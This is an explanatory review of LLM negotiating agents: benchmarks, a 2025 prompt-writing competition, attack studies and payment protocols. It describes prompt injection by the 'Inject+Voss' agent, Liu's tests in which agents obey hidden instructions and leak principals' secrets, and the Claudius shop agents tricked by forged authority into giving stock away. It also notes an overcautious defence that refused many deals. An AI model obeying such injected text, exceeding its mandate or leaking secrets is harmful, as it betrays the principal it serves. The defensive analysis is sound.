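An agent that learns the other side's priorities should be able to propose better exchanges. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, using a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery, model and warranty. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the work with DeepSeek-R1. Informed agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. There were 100 negotiations with neither side informed, 100 with both informed, 100 with only the buyer informed and 100 with only the seller informed. Each agent's score could range from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal contract.

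When only the seller was informed, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719, while the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is less certain, but there was no sign that the information helped the seller. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had earlier found, similarly, that agents who knew the other side's limit won less of the surplus.

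Informed buyers understood the information, correctly identifying the seller's main priorities in their private reasoning more than 70 per cent of the time by the middle of the negotiation. But sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was almost the same as when the buyer gave way. It depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how important price was to either side.

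In the machine sale, this seller's agent would learn that the factory needs the machine quickly and offer delivery in one week instead of four, still at $900. The factory's gain would rise from $100 to $300, and the seller's would fall to zero. A better agent would offer one-week delivery only if the factory paid $1,050.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to teach this habit with a template. Before each offer, an agent had to name a term it would concede and a term it wanted in exchange. Among informed agents, the average distance to the nearest efficient deal hardly changed, going from 0.053 to 0.058. Failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 in 100, but that could be chance, since two runs of an identical set-up with uninformed agents and no template produced 13 and 5 failures. Each agent could write a sensible exchange, but the two sides' proposals often didn't fit together over several turns.

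Newer models don't all share this weakness. In November 2026, Erdogan and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7, each against copies of itself. In one game, two agents exchanged goods that they valued differently. When the researchers gave agents the other side's exact values instead of a ranking of its preferences, the joint gain of Claude Sonnet 5's agents rose from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent of the maximum. The joint gain of GPT-6 Sol's agents fell from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent, as they made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total.

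The effect was larger when they bargained over a single price. When agents knew each other's exact limits, rather than only that a deal was possible, Grok 4.7's average Nash score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, while GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83. These figures come from only 15 pairs of limits, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, but the models clearly responded differently. With models like Grok 4.7, the factory has a further reason to reveal that it values speed while keeping its exact limit private.

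### Deals that fail after signing

All these scores assume that both sides carry out the deal. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates trade deals that countries may be unable to carry out. Six fictional countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's imports over five years. Software rejects agreements with impossible terms, and exporters that have promised more than they can produce must ration their deliveries. The main score combines growth, unemployment, inflation, trade balance and progress towards import and export targets.

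The researchers compared five kinds of agent in 100 games. The three that used a language model all ran on GPT-4o-mini:

| Agent | Proposals accepted | Outcome score | Targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 | 9.2% |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 | 28.4% |
| Model with a prompt | 75% | 57.1 | 43.6% |
| Model with memory of the current game | 80% | 60.2 | 54.8% |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 | 71.3% |

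TACTIC, the researchers' own design, records what each deal delivered, keeps a profile of each opponent and checks terms before signing. In a separate run of 20 games, its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2. A version that could not carry lessons between games reached 65.2.

Kong and colleagues conclude that agreement rates are a poor guide to value. Their table only partly supports this, because both measures rank the five agents in the same order. But agreement rates don't show how large the differences in value are. TACTIC reached agreement only ten percentage points more often than the prompted model, but met 71.3 per cent of its targets, compared with the prompted model's 43.6 per cent. The researchers also designed the test and the winning agent together, and warn that its advantage may not appear in simpler negotiations. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the scores are weak evidence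 of what current models could do.

As can happen in ordinary purchasing, a seller's agent might promise one-week delivery to ten factories when the workshop can finish only six machines in a week. A test that scores the negotiations on the day of signing would count all ten as successful, even though four factories would then wait with idle production lines. A test should therefore set a production limit for the seller's agent and score the agent on the machines delivered on time.

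### Roles, wording and rivals

A benchmark score describes a model in a particular role, with particular instructions and opponents, and may not hold in other settings. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 closed more deals than any other model, but as a seller in Zhu and colleagues' tests, it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. Bergemann and colleagues gave their agents detailed bargaining advice, while Zhu and colleagues gave theirs brief instructions. The two teams also used different products and different ways of registering a deal.

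As in the earlier tournaments, the choice of opponents in the supply-contract experiments affected which agent looked best. Qwen3-Max took 91.4 per cent of the surplus as a buyer when the seller was another copy of itself, but much of that was due to the copy's weakness as a seller. Against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, it took about 60 per cent as a buyer and only 27.3 per cent as a seller. The three strongest models signed no losing contracts against their own copies. In 1,440 negotiations between different companies' models, there were three losing contracts, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

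Small changes to the set-up also moved money from one side to the other. When the agents in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* could exchange only numbers, GPT-5-mini's share of the surplus as a buyer rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. The delay charge written in the prompt had the strongest effect on the split. Yet all the factors the researchers varied in the main experiment, including the model's strength, explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in the split, so one or two trial negotiations reveal very little about an agent.

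*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) raises a similar concern about Abdelnabi and colleagues' six-party sports-zone game. When other researchers repeated that test, the results depended on the model and the software settings.

Most of these tests also pair one buyer with one seller, whereas the factory could ask several suppliers. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that leading models selling to several buyers focused on the bids they already had and neglected to explore the alternatives, a failure that two-party tests can't detect.

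Results against other models also don't predict results against people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several language models earned similar totals within their own groups but traded in different ways. *PieArena* (2026) compares 167 negotiations between people at a business school with more than 25,000 between models.

The largest gap between these tests and real use may be that benchmarks give each agent its principal's exact private values, while a real agent has to find them out. An agent could therefore score perfectly in every test above and still bargain hard for something its principal doesn't want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees after a short chat. An agent's ranking of the books matched its principal's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

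### A test a developer could run

The factory's developer could turn these lessons into the following procedure, using ordinary code to run the negotiations and calculate the scores.

1. **Write down the values and check them.** The factory gains $1,000 minus the price for four-week delivery, and $1,200 minus the price for one week. Ask the purchasing manager to choose between pairs of deals, such as four weeks at $850 and one week at $1,000. The formula predicts the second, with a gain of $200 instead of $150. If the manager chooses the first, correct the formula before testing the agent.
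2. **Create 300 sales with different private values.** In 100 of them, set the seller's cost above the factory's limit for every delivery date. In the rest, vary the surplus from about $20 to $300, and sometimes make fast delivery cost more than it is worth. An agent that always asks for one week should not pass.
3. **Make only a structured offer binding.** It should state the machine, total price, delivery date and any other terms. Save the messages too, so that someone can check what the agent revealed or promised.
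4. **Choose six varied opponents.** Use one concession curve that hardly moves and one that gives way steadily, three language models from different companies, and a seller that opens very high and overstates its costs. Keep one of the six out of development and use it only in the final test. Hostile instructions hidden in messages need separate tests.
5. **Vary the conditions.** Let each side open half of the negotiations, and try several wordings of the agent's instructions. Run a simple concession curve and the old fixed order on the same sales. If the language model earns no more than the curve, the factory has little reason to pay for it.
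6. **Score each negotiation in several ways.** Record any broken limit, the factory's gain, the joint gain as a share of the maximum, the best offer either side made, and whether the seller could deliver. Charge for delay in real time, at about $9.50 a day for this factory.
7. **Report each opponent separately.** An overall failure rate of 2.3 per cent can conceal a rate of 11.5 per cent against one rival. Read the conversations behind the worst results as well as a random sample of the rest.
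8. **Set the pass marks in advance.** The 100 impossible sales give 100 chances to break the limit against each opponent. If the agent never does so, its true failure rate against that opponent could still be as high as 3 per cent, because 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.05. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 negotiations without a failure.

That is a lot of testing for one limit, so the developer should also enforce the limit with code that blocks losing offers. The developer should run the tests with that code off, to see how often the agent breaks the limit, and then with it on, to check that the block works. Both runs need repeating whenever the model, the instructions or the offer form changes.

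## 2025 to 2026: deception, leaks and attacks through the counterpart's messages

In February 2025, more than 250 people entered a competition to write instructions for negotiating agents, which then bargained with one another. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025) ran every agent on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so that the results would depend mainly on what the entrants wrote.

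Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, and their agents negotiated the sale of a used table in a preliminary round. In the final, 197 agents negotiated a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a used chair. Each contract had several terms that the two sides valued differently, as the factory and the seller do with price and delivery.

The organisers scored each agent on what it gained, what the two sides gained together, how few messages it needed and what impression it left. They measured this impression by having the counterpart's model fill in a questionnaire about fairness and satisfaction. In the chair sale, the buyer could get a similar chair from a shop for $120 and the seller could return this one for $40, so at a price of $90 the buyer gained $30 and the seller $50. About a third of the pairs failed to agree, even though every pair had $80 to share.

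Reports of the competition give two correct totals that count different rounds. The early figure of about 120,000 negotiations covers only the final, while later accounts, such as MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), also include the preliminary round. In the final, each of the 197 agents met every other in both roles, which makes 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations per scenario and 115,836 across the three scenarios. The preliminary round had 254 agents and added 254 × 253 = 64,262 negotiations over the sale of a table, for a total of 180,098.

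### Warm and dominant agents

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (how firmly the agent pushed its own interests). Warm agents reached more deals. In the two contract scenarios, this earned them more points overall, although they got less from each deal than colder agents did. Dominant agents got more from each deal.

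The machine sale shows how both can be true. A friendly buyer that closes 80 per cent of its negotiations at $1,080 gains an average of 0.8 × $120 = $96. A harsher buyer that pays $1,030 but closes only half gains an average of 0.5 × $170 = $85.

One entrant's agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to lie about deadlines, issue threats and never show weakness. Other agents often walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport and then use what it learned to get the best possible terms. It rated high on warmth and dominance, and did well at reaching deals and at gaining value from them. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. A factory with an idle production line, for example, might put up with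 a rude seller.

These are correlations, and because entrants chose their own wording, those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. GPT-4o-mini also bargained poorly. In one published conversation, a buyer paid $126 for the chair, with a cushion included, after mentioning that a shop sold a similar chair for $120.

### The agent that asked for its rivals' limits

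Taivo Pungas, an executive at Pactum, a company that sells negotiating software, entered an agent called "Inject+Voss". It sent its counterpart a message disguised as a routine system request to list its planned offers, including the last and best. The message falsely stated that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. If the counterpart complied, Inject+Voss accepted the best offer on the list. Otherwise, it answered every proposal with a question from the negotiation trainer Chris Voss: "How am I supposed to do that?"

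Vaccaro and colleagues rank Pungas's agent second for value claimed, but Pungas reports in *How I Negotiated My Way To Being 'Most Valuable'* that it won that category. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left, which kept it from winning overall. A poor impression would matter less in a single sale to a stranger.

The technique is a form of prompt injection. It works because a language model reads its instructions and the conversation as one sequence, with labels marking where each part came from. According to Pungas, the competition's software labeled the counterpart's messages "user", which normally marks the person the model is working for, and only a note of the speaker's role distinguished the two.

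Pungas found that cruder methods also worked. When a counterpart claimed to have lost its record of the agents' offers and asked for a reminder, the agents often came close to revealing their limits. They tended to stick to a position once they had disclosed it, and attempts to convince them that they had already offered a better price failed.

The overall winner, NegoMate, instead wrote a long private analysis before bargaining. It covered its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities, and its instructions told it to keep the analysis hidden. In a published chair sale, it set a minimum of $100 in its notes and sold the chair for exactly that. A buyer who could read the notes would have known to stop raising its offer at $100.

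### Bluffs and attacks

People often exaggerate when they bargain, so a negotiating agent has to expect some false statements. A bluff misrepresents the counterpart's own position, such as its costs or its other customers. An agent that believes a bluff may overpay, but it is still working for its principal. An attack instead targets the agent's instructions, its confidential information or its understanding of who can give it orders.

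| What the seller does | Example in the machine sale | A sound response |
|---|---|---|
| Misstates its own position | Claims that fast delivery costs it $1,020, when the cost is $900 | Discount the claim and test it with a counteroffer |
| Tries to extract the limit | Asks for the factory's maximum budget on a pretext | Decline, and make an offer instead |
| Disguises instructions as conversation | Writes text that looks like a command from the factory's own software | Treat it as the seller's words, with no authority |
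| Claims false authority | Says that the factory's finance director has approved a higher price | Ask the factory through a separate channel |

A seller who asks a buyer's agent for its budget is bargaining normally, and the agent can refuse. The request becomes an attack if the seller pretends that nobody will see the answer, because that deceives the agent about who is reading.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much damage such tactics do. Agents negotiated for a simulated principal in 18 kinds of dispute or sale, including refunds, medical bills and rent. The counterpart was a script that conceded by fixed rules, and Liu ran each situation with seven different tactics. An agent succeeded if it reached an acceptable deal where one existed, or walked away where none did, without exceeding its authority or disclosing a secret. These are the averages for 17 models, with the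 changes calculated before rounding:

| Counterpart's tactic | Success rate | Change from cooperative, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 38% | – |
| Invents a legal or policy limit on its offer | 38% | +1 |
| Sets a false deadline | 37% | 0 |
| Asks for private information on a pretext | 35% | −3 |
| Opens low and concedes slowly | 30% | −7 |
| Claims an offer is final when it is not | 29% | −9 |
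| Hides instructions in its message | 25% | −12 |

The false deadline and the invented limit were purely verbal bluffs and had no measurable effect. The script also changed how it conceded when it claimed to make a final offer, so that tactic's effect was not due to the wording alone. Hidden instructions did the most damage on average, although some other tactic did more damage to nine of the models.

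Agents followed hidden instructions in 5 to 57 per cent of the cases where they received them, depending on the model. One agent disclosed its principal's passport number and home address in response to a fake compliance check. Skill at negotiating gave little protection. The most successful model overall, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, followed hidden instructions 25 per cent of the time, while a small model that succeeded in only a quarter of its negotiations had the lowest rate.

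All 17 were open models with at most 120 billion parameters, and Liu turned their step-by-step reasoning off or kept it low. The leading commercial models may well resist better, so the rates are more representative of cheap agents that a company might run on its own computers.

### Two shops that gave away their stock

Liu's invented policy limit restricted only what the counterpart could offer. Two experiments with a small shop showed that a false claim of authority is more dangerous when it is a claim over the agent itself.

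In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, put a Claude model nicknamed Claudius in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. They talked it into giving out many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it offered them again within days. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) adds that staff goaded it into selling metal cubes at a substantial loss.

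The same agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for help making harmful substances. Its safety training had taught it to recognise dangerous requests, which pleas for discounts don't resemble. Anthropic suspected that the agent's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree.

Anthropic then let The Wall Street Journal try a version in its newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists had access. One told Claudius that it was breaking a nonexistent company rule and had to stop charging, according to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025). Claudius cut every price to zero. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that by the end it had given away a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was more than $1,000 in debt.

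The newsroom version had a second AI agent, Seymour, as its chief executive. A journalist produced forged minutes in which a board suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed the news on to Seymour, which accepted it after some discussion, according to the Journal's article, which To Vima republished. Everything became free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have failed because the long conversation had reached the limit of how much text it could handle at once.

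Because both shops invited mischief and Claudius dealt with people, not other agents, these cases can't show how often such failures would happen in ordinary trade. But they expose a weakness in using one language model to supervise another. Seymour learned of the board's decision from Claudius and had no independent way to check it. A rule in the checkout software that rejected any price below cost would have worked regardless of what was in the minutes.

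### The price of a leak

A seller who learns that the factory would pay $1,200 for fast delivery can ask for $1,199 and refuse to go lower. A rational buyer accepts because the deal is still better than having no machine, but it gains only $1 instead of the $150 it would get from an equal split. The leak costs the factory $149, even though the deal stays within all of its limits.

By comparison, Stanford HAI reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more in simulated retail negotiations, or $21 on a $1,050 machine. One careless sentence could therefore cost the buyer about seven times as much as having a weaker agent. The seller can also use the disclosed figure again the next time the factory needs a machine.

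Liu's scripted counterpart behaves like this seller. When it detects a disclosed limit, it offers exactly that amount and does not move from it. Liu tested a rule-based agent, which captured 70 per cent of the best gain available to it. When Liu added one sentence stating the agent's limit and changed nothing else, the agent captured none of that gain. Two language models lost about 30 percentage points when the sentence was added, comparing only negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without it.

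Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that many language models would not exploit a leak so thoroughly. But a seller doesn't need a capable model for this, because a few lines of ordinary code can hold the price at the leaked figure.

The models in Liu's tests disclosed their principals' limits in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations. If the factory's agent disclosed its limit at those rates and every seller took full advantage, the factory would lose an average of $3 to $119 a machine. All but one of the models disclosed their limit more often than they accepted a deal that broke it, so a test that checks only for broken limits would miss most of the failures.

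Some disclosures came as threats. One agent seeking a credit on an internet bill warned that its client would file a complaint unless the company offered at least $145, which was the lowest amount the client would accept. The agent got exactly $145.

An agent's offers can also reveal its limit. Suppose the factory's agent raises its bid by $30 a round, from $960 in round two to $1,050 in round five. A seller who knows that the deadline is round ten can predict a final offer of $1,200. The agent has said nothing about its budget, so a filter on its messages would find nothing to block. Varying the size of the steps at random makes the limit harder to infer, though the seller can still learn something from the overall direction.

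### Hiding the limit from the model that talks

Developers often put an agent's price limit in the model's instructions and tell the model to keep it secret. The buyer's prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, does this and also forbids the agent to accept a price above the limit. Both rules depend on the model following them while a counterpart tries to persuade it to break them.

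A safer design keeps the figures in a separate program. For the factory, that program would hold the $1,000 and $1,200, decide on the next offer and pass only "propose one week at $1,050" to the language model, which would turn it into a polite message. The counterpart cannot trick the model into revealing a number it never received, but the model can still reveal anything else it knows, such as the idle production line.

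Withholding the value of each term from the model is a drawback when the seller proposes something new. Suppose the seller offers delivery in two weeks with free installation for $1,080. If the model had those values, it could evaluate the package at once and propose a better one. Instead, it has to send every package to the other program, which may have no value for installation either. It will therefore miss some exchanges that would benefit both sides, particularly when a deal depends on terms that nobody priced in advance.

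As a compromise, the factory can tell the model that fast delivery is worth an extra $200, but not what the machine itself is worth. The model can then trade speed against price. If the $200 figure leaks, the seller could hold out for $1,100 for one-week delivery when the alternative is four weeks at $900. The factory would then gain $100 instead of $150, so the leak would cost it $50, about a third of what it would lose if its full limit leaked.

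Another option is for a trusted program to receive both limits and report only whether they leave room for a deal. Erdogan and colleagues simulated this by telling agents that a verifier had confirmed that a profitable price existed, while keeping the exact limits hidden. The agents can then avoid hopeless talks without learning each other's limits. But the program must not answer repeated questions, because a seller who could submit one false cost after another would need only about ten answers to find the factory's limit to the nearest dollar within a $1,000 range.

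### Treating incoming text as data

A developer can help a model resist disguised instructions by putting the counterpart's words in a clearly marked field and telling the model that nothing inside it is a command. The competition's software did roughly the opposite, labeling the counterpart's messages as if they came from the model's own user. Marking takes little effort and keeps the whole message, but it only makes the model less likely to obey the disguised instructions, since the model still reads them alongside its own.

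Stronger separation uses two components. The first reads the seller's message but has no access to secrets and cannot act. It fills in a short form with the price, delivery date and other expected terms, and ordinary code checks that each entry is a valid number or date. The second component sees only this form when it decides on the next offer. A command hidden in the message cannot reach the second component, but it could still make the first enter the wrong price, so the factory should confirm the terms in a structured offer before it commits.

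The drawback is that a form loses any offer it has no space for, such as installation. He and colleagues' parser had the same problem in 2018, when it recorded a seller's price but not the free delivery. Developers can add a free-text box for unexpected terms, but an attacker can write in it too, so it is safest to send its contents to a person.

### Accepting offers by a rule in code

Pungas recommends letting language models handle the wording while ordinary programs do the arithmetic and check the limits. Pactum sells negotiating software, so he has a commercial interest in this advice, but he has also seen first-hand how easily agents without such checks give way. For the factory, the check would be a few lines of code that read the structured offer and reject any price above $1,000 for four weeks or $1,200 for one. The limits can come from a mandate the principal has approved.

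The code can check only terms for which it has a value. If an offer includes installation, the code must either reject it, which loses some good deals, or refer it to a person, which takes time. The code will also approve a price of $1,199, so it does not protect against a seller who has discovered the limit.

### How much the defences help

Liu tried three defences on one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Without them, it reached a deal in 59 per cent of negotiations, disclosed its limit in 40 per cent and succeeded in 30 per cent. Adding a checklist of an agent's duties to the instructions made no measurable difference. Code that blocked unauthorised commitments removed nearly all the unauthorised deals, but it did not inspect messages, so the agent kept disclosing secrets. The overall success rate did not clearly improve, because blocking a bad deal does not produce a good one and a negotiation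 counts as a failure if the agent discloses its limit.

The third defence was a set of instructions from PrincipalBench, another test of loyalty to a principal. The instructions reduced breaches, but the agent reached deals in only 26 per cent of negotiations and its success rate fell by seven points.

That much caution could cost the factory more than the leaks would. Suppose each deal is worth $150 without a leak and $1 with one, and leaks are equally common in successful and failed talks. The unprotected agent would gain an average of $53 per negotiation even if sellers exploited every leak, while the cautious agent would gain only $39 even if it never leaked. The deal and leak rates behind these estimates come from a single small model in consumer disputes, and a stronger model might be discreet without refusing so many deals.

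Anthropic is weighing the same trade-off, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. A person familiar with the work said the company wants its agents to be sceptical of their counterparts without being too suspicious.

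## 2025 to 2026: protocols, mandates and checks before a deal binds

Bargaining programs of the 1990s could make only the moves their rules allowed, so they couldn't give away a shop's stock. A language model can discuss any proposal, and a persuasive counterpart can talk some models into deals that lose money. Developers have responded by bringing back fixed rules at the point where a deal becomes binding, while the model still handles the conversation. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the manual for a system of signed payment permissions, explains that trust can't rest only on the "ambiguous, probabilistic outputs of a large language model".

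To combine the two, a company's agent must be able to reach other agents, use the company's tools and records, and prove that it is allowed to pay. Three open protocols now cover these needs, but none specifies how an agent should bargain.

| Protocol | What it carries | What it leaves open | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Messages and tasks between agents | What to offer and when to concede | 1.0, March 2026 |
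| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | An agent's requests to tools and data | Whether a request is wise | 2026-07-28 |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Signed authority to buy and pay | How the parties arrive at the terms | 0.2, as of August 2026 |

### Messages and tools

Google launched A2A in April 2025. By April 2026 more than 150 organisations supported it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. In August it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

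*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how the A2A protocol works. Each agent publishes a file called a card at a fixed web address. The card lists what the agent can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends a message, which usually opens a task. The task passes through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed", and may produce a result, such as a document. Neither agent sees the other's tools, memory or model, which suits negotiating agents that need to keep their limits private.

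In the machine sale, the factory's agent could send an offer of $1,000 for one-week delivery. The seller's agent could set the task to "input required" and counter at $1,100. A2A would carry both messages, but it has no standard field for a price. "Completed" means only that the task has ended, so the agents need their own rule for when a sale becomes binding. A completed task accepts no further messages, so changing the delivery date later would require a new task. An early version of the A2A specification lists negotiation among its goals, but this refers to agents negotiating whether to exchange text, files or structured data.

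An impostor can publish a card in a supplier's name. Version 1.0 supports signed cards, and a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". The factory can use a signature to check who published the card, but not how honestly the agent bargains.

MCP connects an agent to tools and data. The factory's agent could use it to read the production schedule or to submit an offer for checking. The fifth version (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026), dated 28 July 2026, removed sessions from the protocol. Every request now carries its own version number and client identity, so any copy of a server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If an application has to remember something between requests, it issues an identifier that the model passes back each time.

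A program that checks prices should therefore load the limits of the factory's mandate from its own records, though the model can supply the mandate's identifier. If the model supplied the limits with each request, a seller could change them by planting an instruction in a message. The same release lets a tool stop partway through a request and ask the user to confirm, which a purchasing tool could use for unusual offers.

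### Signed authority to pay

AP2 covers the purchase itself. Its designers treat the buyer's agent as a potential attacker because a counterpart may have manipulated it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* therefore requires ordinary code to do all validation, even when a participant otherwise uses a language model.

The protocol has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate authorises the purchase of particular goods and goes to the seller. A payment mandate authorises the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate states conditions, such as a budget, that the user approves in advance. A closed mandate approves one finished transaction. When the user is absent, the agent closes the mandate with its own signing key. The open mandate names that key, which shows that the agent had permission.

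Before that can happen, the seller must sign a document with the exact terms. The closed checkout mandate contains a hash of this document, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone changes $1,050 to $1,060, the hash no longer matches and the mandate does not apply. The seller checks the finished purchase against every condition in the open checkout mandate and returns a signed receipt accepting or rejecting the purchase. When shops use AP2 through the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for online purchases, any attempt to complete a purchase without mandates must fail.

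Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, in April 2026. According to the FIDO Alliance (2026), its members will develop it alongside Verifiable Intent, a related system from Mastercard. Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't cover how one agent passes its authority to another, or how the parties resolve a dispute. A signed purchase also doesn't show that the goods arrived. The draft *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026) proposes an addition that would verify delivery and issue instructions for money held in escrow.

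### A design for the machine sale

The following design combines the protocols with defences supported by tests of manipulated agents, in the order a purchase would use them. No single protocol prescribes all of it.

1. Record the preferences. The purchasing manager enters $1,000 for four-week delivery and $1,200 for one week, lists the approved sellers, and sets Friday as the deadline. The language model can't read the two limits.
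2. Sign the mandate. The manager sees these conditions on a screen that ordinary code controls, and signs them. AP2 calls such a screen a trusted surface and bars language models from running it, so that a manipulated agent can't show the manager one set of conditions and submit another.
3. Let the model negotiate. A separate program picks each offer, and the model writes the messages and interprets the replies. Nothing in the conversation binds the factory.
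4. Run the check before commitment, a test outside the language model that every offer must pass before it binds the principal. Code reads the seller's signed offer, looks up what that delivery date is worth and subtracts the total price. It also confirms the seller, the goods and the deadline, and looks for terms it doesn't recognise.
5. Sign the deal. The checking program holds the signing key and uses it only on offers that pass. If the model could use the key directly, a seller who persuaded it to sign would bypass the check.
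6. Log the result. The factory keeps the mandate, the signed offer, the receipts and the conversation, with the versions of the model and the strategy that produced them.

Suppose the agents agree in conversation on one-week delivery for $1,050, but the seller's agent sends a signed offer for $1,050 with delivery in 28 days. The change may be a trick or a mistake in filling out the form. A language model that has just discussed one-week delivery for ten messages could easily overlook it, and a simple price cap of $1,200 would let the offer through. The check compares the $1,050 price with the $1,000 that a machine delivered in 28 days is worth to the buyer, calculates a $50 loss and rejects the offer.

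The checking program tells the model that the delivery date differs from the agreed one, which reveals nothing about the limits. The model asks for a correction, and the seller sends a new offer with delivery in seven days. This one leaves the factory a gain of $150, so the program signs it. Other offers might fare as follows:

| Signed offer | Factory's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1,050, 28 days | −$50 | Rejected |
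| $1,050, 7 days | $150 | Signed |
| $1,050, 7 days, with a two-year service contract | Unknown | Sent to a person |
| $1,190, 7 days | $10 | Signed, unless the mandate requires a larger gain |

The seller should get the same kind of reply whether the check or the bargaining strategy rejected an offer, so that repeated offers don't reveal the limit.

AP2 has a similar problem, because the seller has to evaluate every condition in an open checkout mandate. The standard conditions in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* cover the permitted sellers and goods, which are harmless to reveal. A developer can define a new type of condition for the factory's price limit, which depends on the delivery date. But if that condition went into the checkout mandate, the seller would see both limits, $1,000 and $1,200. A dishonest seller could then reject the purchase and ask for $1,199.

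The factory can avoid this by keeping the detailed price rule in its own check. The checkout mandate then names only the machine and the approved sellers, and the payment mandate gives the payment companies a ceiling of $1,200. However, AP2 allows a seller to also be one of those companies, in which case it would still see the ceiling.

The factory may also be bargaining with three suppliers at once when it needs only one machine. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting a second open mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first. The checking program should enforce that rule, because the model could fail to account for an earlier acceptance and buy two machines.

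### Checking the messages between agents

A program placed between the two agents could also check how they bargain. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, published in August 2026, proposes such a program for A2A and tests a version of the idea. For alternating offers, each message must be an offer, an acceptance or an exit, with a turn number and a fixed deadline. If a message breaks a firm rule, the program returns it to the sender. If an agent's new offer is worse for itself than its last one, the program marks the offer as a possible mistake but lets it through.

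In the bargaining test, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the second had the opposite values. Splitting both goods equally yields 300 points in total. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields 400, so an even split is 75 per cent efficient. The researchers ran 30 negotiations for each combination of model and method, with the same model on both sides.

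| Model and method | Deals | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed messages | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed messages with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed messages | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed messages with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

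The checks made little difference to average efficiency. Their clearest benefit was that Llama 3.1's results varied less. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports the same effect for Llama 4 Scout, but with only 30 negotiations, the fall in variation from 6.6 to 5.8 points could easily be chance. It makes sense that checks of this kind don't lead to better deals, since an even split of both goods breaks none of the rules.

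The fixed messages may have helped more than the checks did. They raised Llama 4 Scout's efficiency by about seven points. Their effect on the number of deals was smaller than measured, because the software used to detect agreements in the free conversations missed some. The researchers read Llama 3.1's three apparent failures and found that two were agreements, which puts its true agreement rate at about 97 per cent.

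The second test was an auction with Vickrey's rule, under which the winner pays the second-highest bid and bidding one's true value is the best strategy. The three bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. The bidder who valued it most won every time with both models. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, but Llama 3.1 did so only once.

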